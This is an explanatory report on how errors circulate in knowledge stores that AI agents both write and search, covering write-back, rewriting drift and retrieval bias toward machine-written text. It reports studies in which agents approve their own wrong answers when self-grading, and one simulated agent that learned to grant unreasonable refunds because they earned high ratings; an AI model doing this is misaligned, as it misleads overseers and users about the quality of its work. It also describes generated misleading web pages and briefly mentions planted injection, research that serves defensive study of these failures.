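# Contamination loops in knowledge bases that AI agents both write and read

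## How a shared store turns agents' output into their input

Companies, software teams and individuals keep knowledge bases, which are collections of articles, notes and records that people search for answers. In the past few years, AI systems have begun to write to these collections as well as search them. A system that does both may later find its own statements, or those of another system, and use them as evidence. If one of those statements is wrong, the system bases new text on the error and adds that text to the same collection.

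A shared store is any collection of text that several AI agents can search and at least one can write to. Contamination means that a store contains records that are false, or that agents apply where they do not hold. A contamination loop is the cycle in which an agent retrieves a contaminated record, produces new output influenced by it, and saves that output as a new record.

### Agents, retrieval and write-back

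An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, which here include tools for searching a store and writing to it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, uses the word only for systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Systems whose steps programmers fix in advance are called workflows. An agent repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. In the guide's customer support example, an agent can look up an order, read knowledge-base articles and issue a refund itself. An error in an article can therefore lead the agent to issue an incorrect refund as well as give an incorrect answer.

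Without outside documents, a model can draw only on what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. The weights do not contain a rule that a company adopted last week. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies such information by searching for relevant documents and adding them to the model's context, the text the model works from as it writes. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, traces the method to a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues and describes it as very convenient because a system can consult an outside store without retraining the model.

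*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) divides the procedure into two phases. In the indexing phase, the system splits each document into short passages, or chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Chunks with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. In the answering phase, the system embeds the question in the same way, compares its vector with those of the chunks, and pastes the k most similar chunks, called the retrieved set, into the prompt. Systems often measure similarity with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The retrieved set is usually small. For example, Druck and Smith (2026) used the top ten chunks when they simulated a search engine in *RAG Collapse*.

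Keyword search is the older alternative. Its standard formula, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) calls it a robust baseline, and many systems combine it with embeddings. Systems split documents into chunks because search models match short, coherent passages more reliably than whole articles, according to *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026), an account of an industry deployment. In that deployment, each chunk carries a field that names its source article but not where the article's author got the information.

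Write-back means saving an agent's output into the store from which agents retrieve, so the store is no longer read-only. In *LLM Wiki*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) recommends this practice. A model maintains a wiki of its own summaries, where a single new source may change 10 to 15 pages and good answers are added as new pages. The model then doesn't have to work everything out again for each question. But write-back preserves mistakes as well as insights, and one reader reasonably asked in the comments how to stop invented facts from gradually becoming accepted ones as the model rewrites its pages.

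Du writes the arrangement as two equations, given here without the terms for goals and feedback:

a(t) = π(x(t), R(M(t), x(t)))

M(t+1) = U(M(t), x(t), a(t))

At step t, the agent π receives an input x(t) and whatever the search R finds in the memory M(t), and produces an action a(t). The update U then computes the next state of the memory, M(t+1), partly from that action. With write-back, the action therefore changes what later searches can find. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says of the agent that "its output becomes its input". In read-only RAG, M(t+1) = M(t), so no answer affects a later one.

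### The loop in five steps

An invented online shop gives customers 30 days to ask for a refund. The terms of sale, which set this period, are in a legal folder outside the company wiki. A ticket agent closes a support case and adds a wiki page that gives the refund period as 14 days. A guide agent finds the page and copies the figure into a customer guide, which also goes into the wiki. Weeks later, a customer asks for a refund on a purchase made 20 days earlier. A chat agent searches the wiki, finds both the page and the guide, treats them as two confirmations and refuses the refund.

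The loop behind this has five steps.

1. Write: the ticket agent saves its page. The page may be false, or true only of a narrower case such as sale items.
2. Index: the search system splits the page into chunks and computes their vectors. A badly placed split can separate "14 days" from the condition that limited it.
3. Retrieve: the guide agent searches for the refund period and receives the best-matching chunks. A false fact can be as relevant to the topic as the true one, so, as *ConsistencyGate* (2026) points out, a retriever that does its job passes the error on.
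4. Answer: the guide agent writes from the retrieved set. It may repeat the false period and drop any hedge that came with it.
5. Write again: the guide goes into the wiki. The error now has a second record in different words, and nothing in the guide need show that it came from the first.

The chat agent mistakenly counts one source as two. Suppose a record with the 14-day figure is nine times as likely to appear if the figure is right as if it is wrong. One such record moves even odds to 9 to 1, and two independent ones would move them to 81 to 1. But the guide agent didn't check the page and would have written 14 days whether or not the page was right, so the odds should stay at 9 to 1. If the chat agent now saves a note that two sources confirm the 14-day rule, the next reader will find three apparent sources for it.

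*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily agents repeat what they find in a shared store. Teams of six agents worked for six rounds with a store that logged every write and retrieval, and a separate model then answered questions from the store alone. When the store held a false belief and nothing that contradicted it, this model asserted the falsehood in 97 to 99 percent of tests, across four families of models that included Claude Opus 5. This was partly because all the scenarios were fictional, so the model had no knowledge of its own to check against the store. But much the same is true of real details such as a shop's refund period, which a model is unlikely to have learned in training.

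Some shared stores are designed to count agreement. In *OpenKAGE* (2026), several agents explore separately, and a merging agent pools their lessons for all of them to reuse. The merging agent's instructions describe independent reproduction as "the core credibility signal" and tell it to note in the record when several sources confirmed a lesson. This is sensible as long as the agents worked independently. But once they have read the pooled lessons, two of them may submit the same lesson because both found it there, and the merging agent sees only their distilled experience, not the underlying memories. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes Spark, a shared memory service that合 folds a contribution into an existing entry as supporting evidence when it restates what the entry already says. In the shop example, such a rule could record the guide as support for the page it came from.

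### Three kinds of store

The smallest kind of store is the memory of an agent or a team of agents. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, documentation for one such product, describes a directory of text files that persists across sessions. Several sessions can share a directory, and by default each can read and write to it. Operators can restrict write access, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a read-only store for a whole organisation alongside writable stores for individual users. People can open and correct the files, but agents do most of the reading, so it may be a long time before a person sees a wrong note.

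People and agents both write and read company wikis and document systems. Atlassian, which makes the wiki software Confluence, reports that teams invoke agents there more than 5 million times a month. The agents can edit live pages, including from outside tools such as Claude and ChatGPT. In customer support, *Fuel your AI with a knowledge base built in days, not months* (Storck, 2025) presents a Zendesk product that drafts help articles from the past 90 days of solved tickets. The drafts are labelled "AI-generated" and need an administrator's approval. The company can then connect the finished help centre to an AI agent that answers customers. If AI agents also solved some of those tickets, the loop is complete, and the administrator's approval is the only human check in it. Both accounts come from vendors, and they show that agents write and read in these systems but don't measure how often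 errors recirculate.

The public web is the largest store, and almost anyone can add to it, including people who plant instructions for agents to follow (known as injection). Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages and corrected for the errors of AI-text detectors. They estimate that about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6 percent on the most prominent domains, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5 percent on the least connected ones. An agent searching the web can therefore find a great deal of other models' output, though these figures don't measure accuracy and a machine-written page may be accurate.

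Responsibility for corrections also differs, because a company can edit its own wiki but not a stranger's website. A record can also move from one kind of store to another. When the shop publishes its customer guide, the 14-day error passes from the wiki to the public web.

### Keeping records and overwriting them

An append-only store accepts new records but never changes or removes old ones. Chen and colleagues study this case because its consequences can be worked out exactly. If a store of n records holds at least one true record, the false share can never exceed (n − 1)/n. In their experiments the ceiling was 0.9938, or one true record among about 160. False records are never removed either. If one record in ten is false, adding 90 true records lowers the false share to one in a hundred, but the false record remains. Only records about refunds compete to be retrieved for the refund question,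 so 90 new pages about parking would not dilute a false record about refunds.

Contradictions also accumulate in these stores. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) observe in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that append-only systems often have no way to mark one record as replacing another. An agent that retrieves both the 14-day page and a later 30-day page then has no principled way to choose between them.

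Where agents can overwrite records, an edit can correct an error or replace correct information with a mistake. An O'Reilly article on agent memory warns that when a new write silently replaces the old one, no evidence of the damage remains. Version histories help. Anthropic's memory stores serve agents only the latest version of a record but keep earlier versions for at least 30 days. Confluence makes every agent action reversible and rejects edits to an outdated copy of a page. Rejecting outdated edits prevents accidental collisions, but it doesn't stop an agent from adding a wrong number to the current version.

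Another limit of overwriting is that it changes only one record at a time. If someone corrects the shop's wiki page but not the customer guide, a later agent may "repair" the page from the guide. Sometimes the store rejects the correction as a near-duplicate of the record it contradicts. "Refunds within 30 days" and "refunds within 14 days", for example, are near-duplicates by most measures. Margalit and colleagues tested a commercial memory service and found that its near-duplicate filter could reject a contradictory record before the service's contradiction detector had examined it.

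Many systems mix the two designs. In Karpathy's wiki, the original sources never change, the model rewrites its summary pages freely, and an append-only log records what it did.

### Retrieval loops and training loops

Everything described so far is a retrieval loop, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The ticket, guide and chat agents could all run on one fixed model, and the error would still spread because the text the model reads has changed. In a training loop, developers train a new model on text that includes earlier models' output, which changes the weights. Over several generations, this can lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy.

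The two loops differ in speed and in how hard they are to undo. A new wiki page can affect the next query, whereas a new web page can affect a model only after the next round of training. Deleting the wiki page ends its direct influence, but not the influence of any copies. There is no equally simple way to delete a sentence from a trained model.

The two loops also differ in how much text each answer draws on. Druck and Smith suggest that the retrieval loop could be more drastic, because an answer rests on a handful of documents rather than on a training set the size of the internet. Chen and colleagues add that chance plays a larger part in retrieval, because an agent reads only k of the n records in the store, while training averages over a whole corpus. Suppose five of the shop's ten refund records are false and a search returns three of the ten at random. The probability that all three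 are false is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or one in twelve, and in that case the agent sees none of the five correct records.

The public web is part of both loops, since agents search it and developers train models on it. Once the shop's guide is online, a shopping agent could retrieve the 14-day figure the same afternoon, and a model trained the following year could learn it.

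## How errors enter the store without an attacker

The ticket agent in the refund example wrote "14 days" without being deceived by an attacker. It may have guessed, applied a rule about sale items to everything, or dropped the words "sale items" while shortening an older page. It may also have imitated earlier tickets that got good grades because the grader liked strict answers. Researchers have tested all four routes, mostly in 2025 and 2026. The evidence is good for guesses, misapplied rules and careless rewriting, but thin for graders' preferences.

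### Guesses saved as facts

A language model sometimes states things its sources don't support. Once an agent saves such a statement, the resulting record usually looks no different from a well-founded one.

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested memory systems that read a user's conversations with an assistant and save facts about the user. In some of the conversations, the assistant mentioned a false detail and the user did not correct it. Five systems saved between 19 and 55 percent of these details. After the researchers added irrelevant material to bring the conversations to about a million tokens (words or parts of words) per user, two of the systems, MemOS and Supermemory, saved 71 and 63 percent of the false details.

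Memobase saved the fewest false details from the shorter conversations, but it also captured only 15 percent of the facts it should have. Some of the researchers work at MemTensor, the company that makes MemOS, so their ranking of the products should be read with some caution. But none of the five did well, and no system's saved records scored above 62 percent for accuracy.

An obvious remedy is to have the agent grade each answer before saving it. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, had models answer factual questions and then grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31 percent of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41 percent and GPT-5.4-mini 54 percent. (The researchers didn't establish the correct answers in the same way for every model, so this isn't a ranking.)

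How many false records this lets in also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If it errs with probability e, approves wrong answers with probability ℓ and approves right answers with probability s, the false share of the approved records is

p = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

Suppose an agent approves 41 percent of its wrong answers and 90 percent of its right ones. On easy questions, where it errs 20 percent of the time, about 10 percent of the approved records are false. On hard questions, where it errs half the time, about 31 percent are. Self-grading therefore removes some errors, but it leaves the store least reliable on the hard questions, where later agents most need help. This calculation covers only the first round, before stored errors have influenced any new answers.

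Stored errors will influence agents, because agents tend to imitate what they retrieve. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes this tendency and reports that selectively saving and deleting records raised performance by an average of 10 percentage points across three agents. Even a store that contains errors from self-grading can be better than none. When Asadolahi and colleagues had agents write database queries, the agent with a self-graded memory got 54.0 percent right, compared with 52.4 percent for an otherwise identical agent without memory.

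### True statements applied to the wrong case

A true record can also cause trouble, for example when an agent applies a 14-day limit for sale items to a full-price coat. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in agents that serve several people and called it unintentional cross-user contamination. One user gives an instruction that makes sense for their own task. The agent stores the interaction, later treats the instruction as a general rule, and gives another user a wrong answer.

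The researchers wrote 34 such instructions and paired each with up to three later tasks on a related subject. They kept only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the instruction in the store. The agent, running on GPT-4o, then attempted each task with and without the earlier interaction in the store, in three trials. The contamination rate is the share of runs in which the added interaction changed the result.

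The researchers used two systems that store different things. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital databases by writing code, and its memory holds past questions, the code that answered them, and background knowledge. They tested it on two sets of patient records, MIMIC-III and eICU. MURMUR simulates a Slack workspace, where the agent sees all of its past conversations with all users.

Yang and colleagues distinguish three types of contamination:

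- Semantic contamination changes what a term means. One user asks for the five most frequent lab tests and wants microbiology cultures included for a dashboard. The next user just asks for the most frequent lab tests and gets a list with cultures in it.
- Transformation contamination changes how the agent processes or presents a result. One user wants hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero". A later user asks how many visits a patient made and gets "nonzero" instead of 1.
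- Procedural contamination changes the workflow. A Slack user agrees that the agent should skip messages with links when it counts activity, because such messages are usually automated. A later user asks for a ranking by total messages and gets one that leaves them out.

Without cleaning, the overall contamination rates were between 57 and 71 percent. The researchers then had a model rewrite each interaction before storage, keeping the core task and removing instructions specific to the user. If the model couldn't separate the two, it stored nothing. The table gives the rates before and after this cleaning, in percent.

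| Data | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack (conversation) | 83 → 0 | 20 → 7 | 67 → 7 | 57 → 6 |
| eICU (questions and code) | 89 → 63 | 67 → 7 | 64 → 50 | 71 → 33 |
| MIMIC-III (questions and code) | 59 → 28 | 69 → 47 | 44 → 41 | 60 → 41 |

Cleaning worked well in Slack because the instruction existed only as text in a conversation, which the cleaner could delete. EHRAgent's memory also held code that the agent had written to follow the instruction, and the cleaner deleted the instruction but left the code. In one case, a user asked how much a patient's respiration reading had changed and wanted only the size of the change. The agent's code subtracted the lowest reading from the highest, when it should have compared the first with the last. After cleaning, the record looked like an ordinary question with ordinary code attached. The next user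 to ask about a change got 26 instead of the correct answer, −1.

Some instructions are easier to remove from code than others. A better cleaner could find a rounding rule, which may sit in a single function call, but a workflow shapes the whole program, so deleting one line won't remove it. How much the agent relies on old code also matters. MIMIC-III queries tend to combine several tables, and Yang and colleagues think the agent copied stored code more often there because writing its own was harder.

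The user may have no way of noticing these failures. In eICU, the agent gave a wrong answer in 98 percent of the failures before cleaning and no answer in the other 2 percent.

The rates of 57 to 71 percent show what GPT-4o did once it was given a misleading record, not how often such errors occur in a real office. The researchers designed the instructions to cause errors in the later tasks. EHRAgent's memory held only five records and it retrieved four of them, which were almost certain to include the relevant one. A company store might hold thousands. Newer models may also be better at recognising that an instruction was meant for someone else.

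The same mistake can happen with a single user. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents defer too much to stored memories, includes a user who believes the popular claim that Einstein coined the saying about insanity and doing the same thing over and over. A memory that accurately records this belief is still poor evidence of who coined the saying.

### Detail lost in rewriting

Agents often shorten, rephrase, translate or merge records instead of copying them word for word, and each pass can change the meaning. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), two small models translated short English texts into another language and back 100 times, while the researchers tracked how many of the original facts survived.

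In one chain, a news report was repeatedly translated through Thai. In the original story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, the story was about a bus that had been fined $50,000. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation, and by the hundredth, the compensation had gone to a small car. Thai did the most damage and French the least. In news articles, the better of the two models lost facts more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Texts also deteriorated when models repeatedly rephrased them. Stricter instructions reduced the drift, and so did a lower temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random.

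Translating text into Thai and back a hundred times is a much harsher test than a company wiki is likely to face. In a milder test, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had small models rephrase hospital notes for five rounds, each time starting from the previous round's output. After each round, they trained separate programs to predict from the notes whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, and which of about 8,000 diagnosis codes applied. Readmission predictions stayed stable, but diagnosis coding gradually got worse, sometimes by a large margin. The notes seem to have kept the general picture of the patient but lost details.

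An exploratory check of individual facts after one rephrasing suggests the same thing. The original notes supported about 90 percent of the claims in one model's versions, but those versions contained only 59 percent of the original facts, and only 31 percent for notes longer than 2,000 words. Rephrasing notes in smaller pieces preserved many more facts but also produced more unsupported claims, because a model that sees only part of a note sometimes makes up the rest.

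Larger models do better but still damage documents they edit repeatedly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and asked for pairs of edits in which the second reversed the first, so error-free editing would restore the original. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merge them again. After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content. The average for all 19 was about half.

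A 25 percent loss over 20 edits would be about 1.4 percent per edit if it were spread evenly. The actual errors were sparse but severe, so a reviewer who checked only a few edits could easily have missed them. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models handled it almost without loss. Tools for editing files and running code didn't help the four models tested with them. These were leading models in April 2026, and their successors may do better.

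Many agent memory systems have a model consolidate the memory by condensing records of past tasks into general lessons and revising those lessons as new tasks arrive. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) found that such lessons often help at first and then do harm. In one test, GPT-5.4 began with 19 grid puzzles it could solve without memory. The researchers gave it the correct solutions and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. After ten passes, it could solve little more than half of the puzzles. When it instead condensed all the solutions at once, it still solved every one.

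Starting from puzzles the model had solved perfectly may exaggerate the fall in accuracy. But on a broader set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy over ten runs still fell from 58.5 percent without memory to 38.5 percent after ten passes with a memory built on correct solutions.

Zhang and colleagues tested which part of updating does the damage by giving GPT-5.4 the same material in the same order under different rules. It scored 43 percent when it could edit old lessons, 50 percent when it could only add new ones, and 70 percent when it also couldn't see the old lessons while writing new ones. It scored 77 percent with the raw records and no lessons. Hiding the old lessons produced a bigger gain than preventing edits, which suggests that a mistaken lesson does much of its harm by influencing the next one, although the researchers call editing in place the most damaging single step.

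Consolidation can also lead an agent to misapply a true lesson, because condensing the lesson may remove the conditions under which it holds. In a simulated household, lessons from one task misled an agent on a similar task that differed by a cleaning step.

More capable models showed the same rise and fall when they had full control of their own memories. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without memory, peaked at 80 and ended at 68. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 and then fell to 48, which was still higher than its score without memory.

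A bad rule may come back after it is deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) points out that a rule shapes what an agent does, and the agent's memory records those actions. A model that later summarises the record may produce the same rule again, which the paper calls error reproduction. The evidence is an association between earlier and later rules, which doesn't prove that one caused the other.

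They also compared two versions of the agent more directly. One saved the guidance it wrote for each task, while the other discarded it afterwards and kept only the records of what had happened. Discarding the guidance worked better in all four settings. On household tasks, it raised the success rate from 27 to 55 percent for Llama-4-Scout, but only from 93 to 96 percent for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next. This is some evidence for designs like Karpathy's wiki, where a model can rebuild a bad summary from the original sources.

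### A grader's preference stored with the work

Systems often store an agent's past work together with a grade, or store it only if the grade was good. Later agents then imitate work that received high grades, which may not be good work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a simulation in which an agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and from then on associated refunds with high ratings.

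Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, tested whether a preference can pass from one agent to another through stored work alone. An agent wrote four answers to each question, and an evaluator that favoured long answers chose which one to store. A second agent then answered new questions using either this store or one filled by a neutral evaluator. Liu measured the distance between the second agent's scores with the two stores. Zero means that the choice of store made no difference, but other values have no obvious everyday meaning.

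With DeepSeek-Chat, the oldest model tested, the distance was 13.2 (95 percent confidence interval 9.1 to 21.1). It fell to 2.0 when a model summarised the stored answers first, probably because summaries shorten long answers. Rewriting therefore removed most of the bias here, although it does a lot of harm elsewhere.

The effect did not appear in two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Liu ran the Claude test only once. A preference for answers that cite authorities seemed to spread in one early run but did not spread in 15 controlled runs. In some of those runs, the candidate answers scored about the same however many authorities they cited, so the preference may barely have entered the store. Even the preference for length was slight, with stored answers averaging 298 words, compared with 290 in the neutral store.

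Liu also reports "no observed safe threshold", but the lowest share of biased memories tested was 20 percent, and nobody has tested one percent, so the finding is less alarming than it sounds. The effect at 20 percent was small, with a distance of 1.2 compared with 9.7 when all the memories were biased. The experiment shows that stored work can carry a grader's preference, but not that it usually does.

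Having a second model grade stored answers doesn't necessarily correct the first model's errors. Asadolahi and colleagues had three GPT-5.4 models re-grade the answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had stored, and the two stronger ones tended to err where Haiku had. When all three agreed, they were right only 21 percent of the time. The researchers then used different graders to lower the scores of suspect records. The correlation between stored scores and the truth rose from 0.22 to 0.32 with the largest GPT-5.4 model, and to 0.81 with a checker that looked up outside evidence. The checker also made mistakes, but they were almost unrelated to Haiku's.

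## Why retrieval tends to favour machine-written text

A false record can mislead an agent only if a search returns it. Large stores often hold many records on one subject, some written by people and some by models, but a search returns only a few of them. In several experiments, machine-written text made up a larger share of the results than of the collection. Researchers disagree about the cause. Search systems may favour a machine-like style, a bias that developers could train away, or they may favour text that answers the question directly, which is what they were built to do.

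### How a ranker scores a passage

A ranker scores every passage against the query and sorts the passages by score. Neither shared words nor similar vectors show whether a passage is true, so the passages stating the 14-day and 30-day refund periods get nearly the same score. Many systems add a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the query together with each of the top hundred or so passages and reorders them.

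Developers train embedding models on queries for which people have marked relevant passages, most often from a large public collection called MS MARCO. The model learns to score marked passages higher than unmarked ones, so any feature that separates the two groups can affect the score, even if it has nothing to do with the query.

Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, showed this with a meaningless feature. In a small training set, they put the string "[X]" in front of 90 percent of the relevant documents and 10 percent of the others. After training on this set, embedding models were worse at finding relevant documents that lacked the string. BM25, which is not trained on labelled examples, was unaffected.

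The researchers then looked for natural equivalents of the string in three leading embedding models. Annotators of the training data had tended to mark comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics as relevant, and had often left niche, fragmentary or highly technical passages unjudged. The models found the first kind of passage more easily, even among otherwise similar Wikipedia paragraphs.

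Wiki pages written by models often fit Valentini and colleagues' description of the text that retrieval favours, although their study didn't test machine-written text. In the refund example, the ticket agent's page is a short, self-contained statement about refunds. The correct refund period is in a clause of a long legal document, which would probably rank lower even if the company added it to the wiki.

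Text written to answer a particular query has a further advantage. A model asked how long customers have to request a refund will usually repeat the terms of the question and write only about the answer. A person writing a page about returns has more to cover, so the refund period may share a chunk with postage costs and opening hours. A good ranker should place the model's text higher, and it would do the same if a person had written that text.

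### Ten rounds of generated text

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on what happens as such text accumulates. The researchers started with a collection of human-written text and 200 questions from each of four public question sets. In the first round, five models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and a Llama 2 model, each wrote a 100-word background document for every question from memory, and the researchers added these documents to the collection.

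In each later round, the search system retrieved five documents per question, and the models wrote new background documents using the retrieved text and their own knowledge. The researchers removed phrases that showed a model had written the text, such as "As an AI language model", and then added the documents to the collection. They ran ten rounds with each of several search systems.

The table shows the percentage of the top five places that generated documents held after the first round. Each question had five generated documents, just enough to fill every place.

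| Search system | Natural Questions | WebQ | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 34 | 20 | 58 | 24 |
| BM25 with the re-ranker MonoT5 | 66 | 56 | 83 | 47 |
| Contriever (embeddings) | 73 | 75 | 80 | 67 |
| BGE (embeddings) | 81 | 84 | 86 | 82 |

Keyword search gave most of the places to human text on three of the four question sets, but adding a re-ranker removed much of this difference. After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10 percent of the top 50 results on all four sets. By then the models had written about 50 documents for each question, enough to fill the whole list, which makes the low share less surprising. Few real knowledge bases contain 50 pages written to answer the same question.

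Chen and colleagues measured retrieval accuracy as the share of questions for which at least one of the top five documents contained the correct answer. The first batch of generated documents usually raised this share, but it then fell between the first round and the last, by an average of 21 percent on Natural Questions and 19 percent on PopQA. Yet the models answered about as many questions correctly at the end as at the beginning.

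For example, suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and each of the 60 has at least one correct document among its top five retrieved documents. Of the 40 questions the model gets wrong, 20 also have a correct document, but the model ignored it or followed the wrong documents that outnumbered it. Retrieval accuracy is therefore 80 percent and answer accuracy is 60 percent. Over the following rounds, the model writes more correct documents for the first 60 questions and more wrong ones for the other 40. Eventually, the top five are all correct for the 60 questions and all wrong for the 40. Retrieval accuracy has then fallen to 60 percent, while answer accuracy has stayed at 60 percent.

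The researchers saw something close to this. In the early rounds, the top five documents often included both correct and incorrect ones. By the tenth round, almost all of them were correct for questions the models answered correctly, and almost none were correct for questions they answered incorrectly. Many answers changed between the first and second rounds, some for the better and some for the worse, but few changed after that. The steady answer accuracy therefore hid a loss, because a better model or a careful reader searching the collection later would no longer find the correct document near the top.

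The retrieved documents also became more alike. The researchers measured this with Self-BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences a text shares with the others in its group. On all four question sets, the score for the top five results rose over the rounds and then levelled off.

A further test, which used BM25 for search, replaced the fixed set of models with steadily stronger ones, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-3.5-Turbo. On Natural Questions, the Self-BLEU score rose from 27.5 to 78.2 out of 100, and human text fell from 78 to 6 percent of the top five results. BM25's resistance to machine-written text in the first round had only delayed this shift. The stronger models gave better answers but didn't stop the convergence.

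Chen and colleagues also found that false documents could rank well. They had the five models write documents supporting a chosen wrong answer to each question. These documents took between 49 and 74 percent of the top five places under three embedding models, and between 18 and 47 percent under BM25. The shares were mostly somewhat lower than for the ordinary generated documents, perhaps because the generating models were told not to use any word from the correct answer.

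Two filters slowed the change but did not stop it. The first used an AI-text detector to remove suspected machine-written documents from the results. It kept human text above 30 percent of the top five on Natural Questions, but answer accuracy fell on every question set, possibly because the detector also removed useful human text. The second filter replaced documents that were too similar to the rest of the top five. It maintained or improved answer accuracy but preserved much less human text.

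### Pages built from search results

The models in *Spiral of Silence* wrote their first documents from memory. On the web, people more often have a model combine existing pages into a new one that will rank well. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) simulated this with 1,000 questions from MS MARCO. The researchers collected ten pages for each question through Google's search service. A small model, GPT-5-nano, then wrote 20 new pages per question, each based on a random selection of the ten originals. It was told to act as a search optimisation specialist and include distinctive keywords from those originals.

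The researchers added one new page per question in each of 20 rounds, until two-thirds of the pool was machine-written. They measured the machine-written share of the pool, of the top ten results, and of the sources the answering model cited. They compared BM25 with a ranker that used GPT-5-nano to reorder the results. The table gives the shares in percent.

| Pool | Top ten, BM25 | Citations, BM25 | Top ten, model-based ranker | Citations, model-based ranker |
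|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 43 | 56 | 45 | 53 |
| 50 | 68 | 77 | 76 | 79 |
| 67 | 81 | 87 | 80 | 82 |

Each step increased the share of machine-written text. Two-thirds of the pool was machine-written, so ten pages chosen at random would have included between six and seven machine-written ones on average, but the rankers returned about eight. Yu and colleagues' figures show higher exposure under the model-based ranker than under BM25 in the earlier rounds, but by the last round the two were almost level, with BM25 slightly ahead. This contradicts their statement that exposure remained consistently higher under the model-based ranker, and the experiment gives little reason to think that one of them is more vulnerable to this kind of page.

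Answer accuracy stayed between about 68 and 71 percent throughout. The researchers call this state "deceptively healthy", because a company that monitored only its answers would not notice that the evidence had changed. They also describe a collapse in source diversity, although they measured who wrote the pages and not how much the pages differed. Diversity is still a concern because every new page drew on the same ten originals. Eight machine-written pages that agree may therefore repeat a single source, as the customer guide repeated the ticket agent's page.

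Greater accuracy may explain some of the extra exposure. A stronger model judged 67 percent of the machine-written pages correct, compared with 52 percent of the originals. A ranker that favoured pages containing the answer would therefore have favoured the machine-written ones even without any bias towards their style.

The second half of the study used pages designed to mislead. GPT-5-nano wrote each one as an engaging article without seeing the originals, and a second step replaced names and figures with plausible wrong ones. With BM25, these pages made up 24 percent of the top ten results when they were half of the pool, and 19 percent when they were two-thirds. With the model-based ranker, they made up at most about one result in a thousand. The answering model rarely cited the misleading pages under either ranker, and with BM25 its accuracy fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

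The model-based ranker's success against the misleading pages is weak evidence that it would catch an honest mistake in a company wiki. Yu and colleagues conclude that the ranker detected and suppressed the misleading pages. It may have, but those pages differed from the first kind in more than accuracy. They were written without the original pages and probably matched the questions less well. BM25, which can't detect falsehood, also gave them far fewer places than their share of the pool. A wiki page containing an honest mistake is more like the first kind, since an agent usually writes it from retrieved material and in the vocabulary of the subject.

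The same small model wrote both kinds of page, but one kind rose in the rankings and the other fell, so machine authorship alone was not enough to put a page at the top.

### Machine style or a better match

Researchers test whether style matters by comparing two versions of the same text. For *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 and ChatGPT rewrite human-written passages without showing them any queries, so the models could not tailor the rewrites to the queries. Human raters checked 50 examples from each of two datasets and found the two versions equally relevant in 98 to 100 percent of cases. The raters were the researchers and their colleagues, but they didn't know which version was which.

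On a set of scientific abstracts, the embedding model ANCE ranked a relevant human-written version first for 15 percent of queries and a relevant Llama 2 rewrite first for 25 percent. BM25 favoured the human versions, ranking them first for 27 percent of queries and the rewrites for 21 percent. After a re-ranker was applied to BM25's results, the figures were 20 percent for the human versions and 40 percent for the rewrites. Dai and colleagues named the preference for machine-written versions source bias. The gap was much smaller over the top five results than in first place, so an agent that reads five passages will be less affected than a person who reads only the first.

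One proposed cause is that machine-written text usually has low perplexity, meaning that a language model can predict it easily. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, rewrote documents at different temperatures and found that the more predictable versions got higher average scores. They then estimated the effect of perplexity for six retrievers on three datasets. The effect was statistically significant and in the expected direction in 10 of the 18 combinations, and they describe it as relatively weak.

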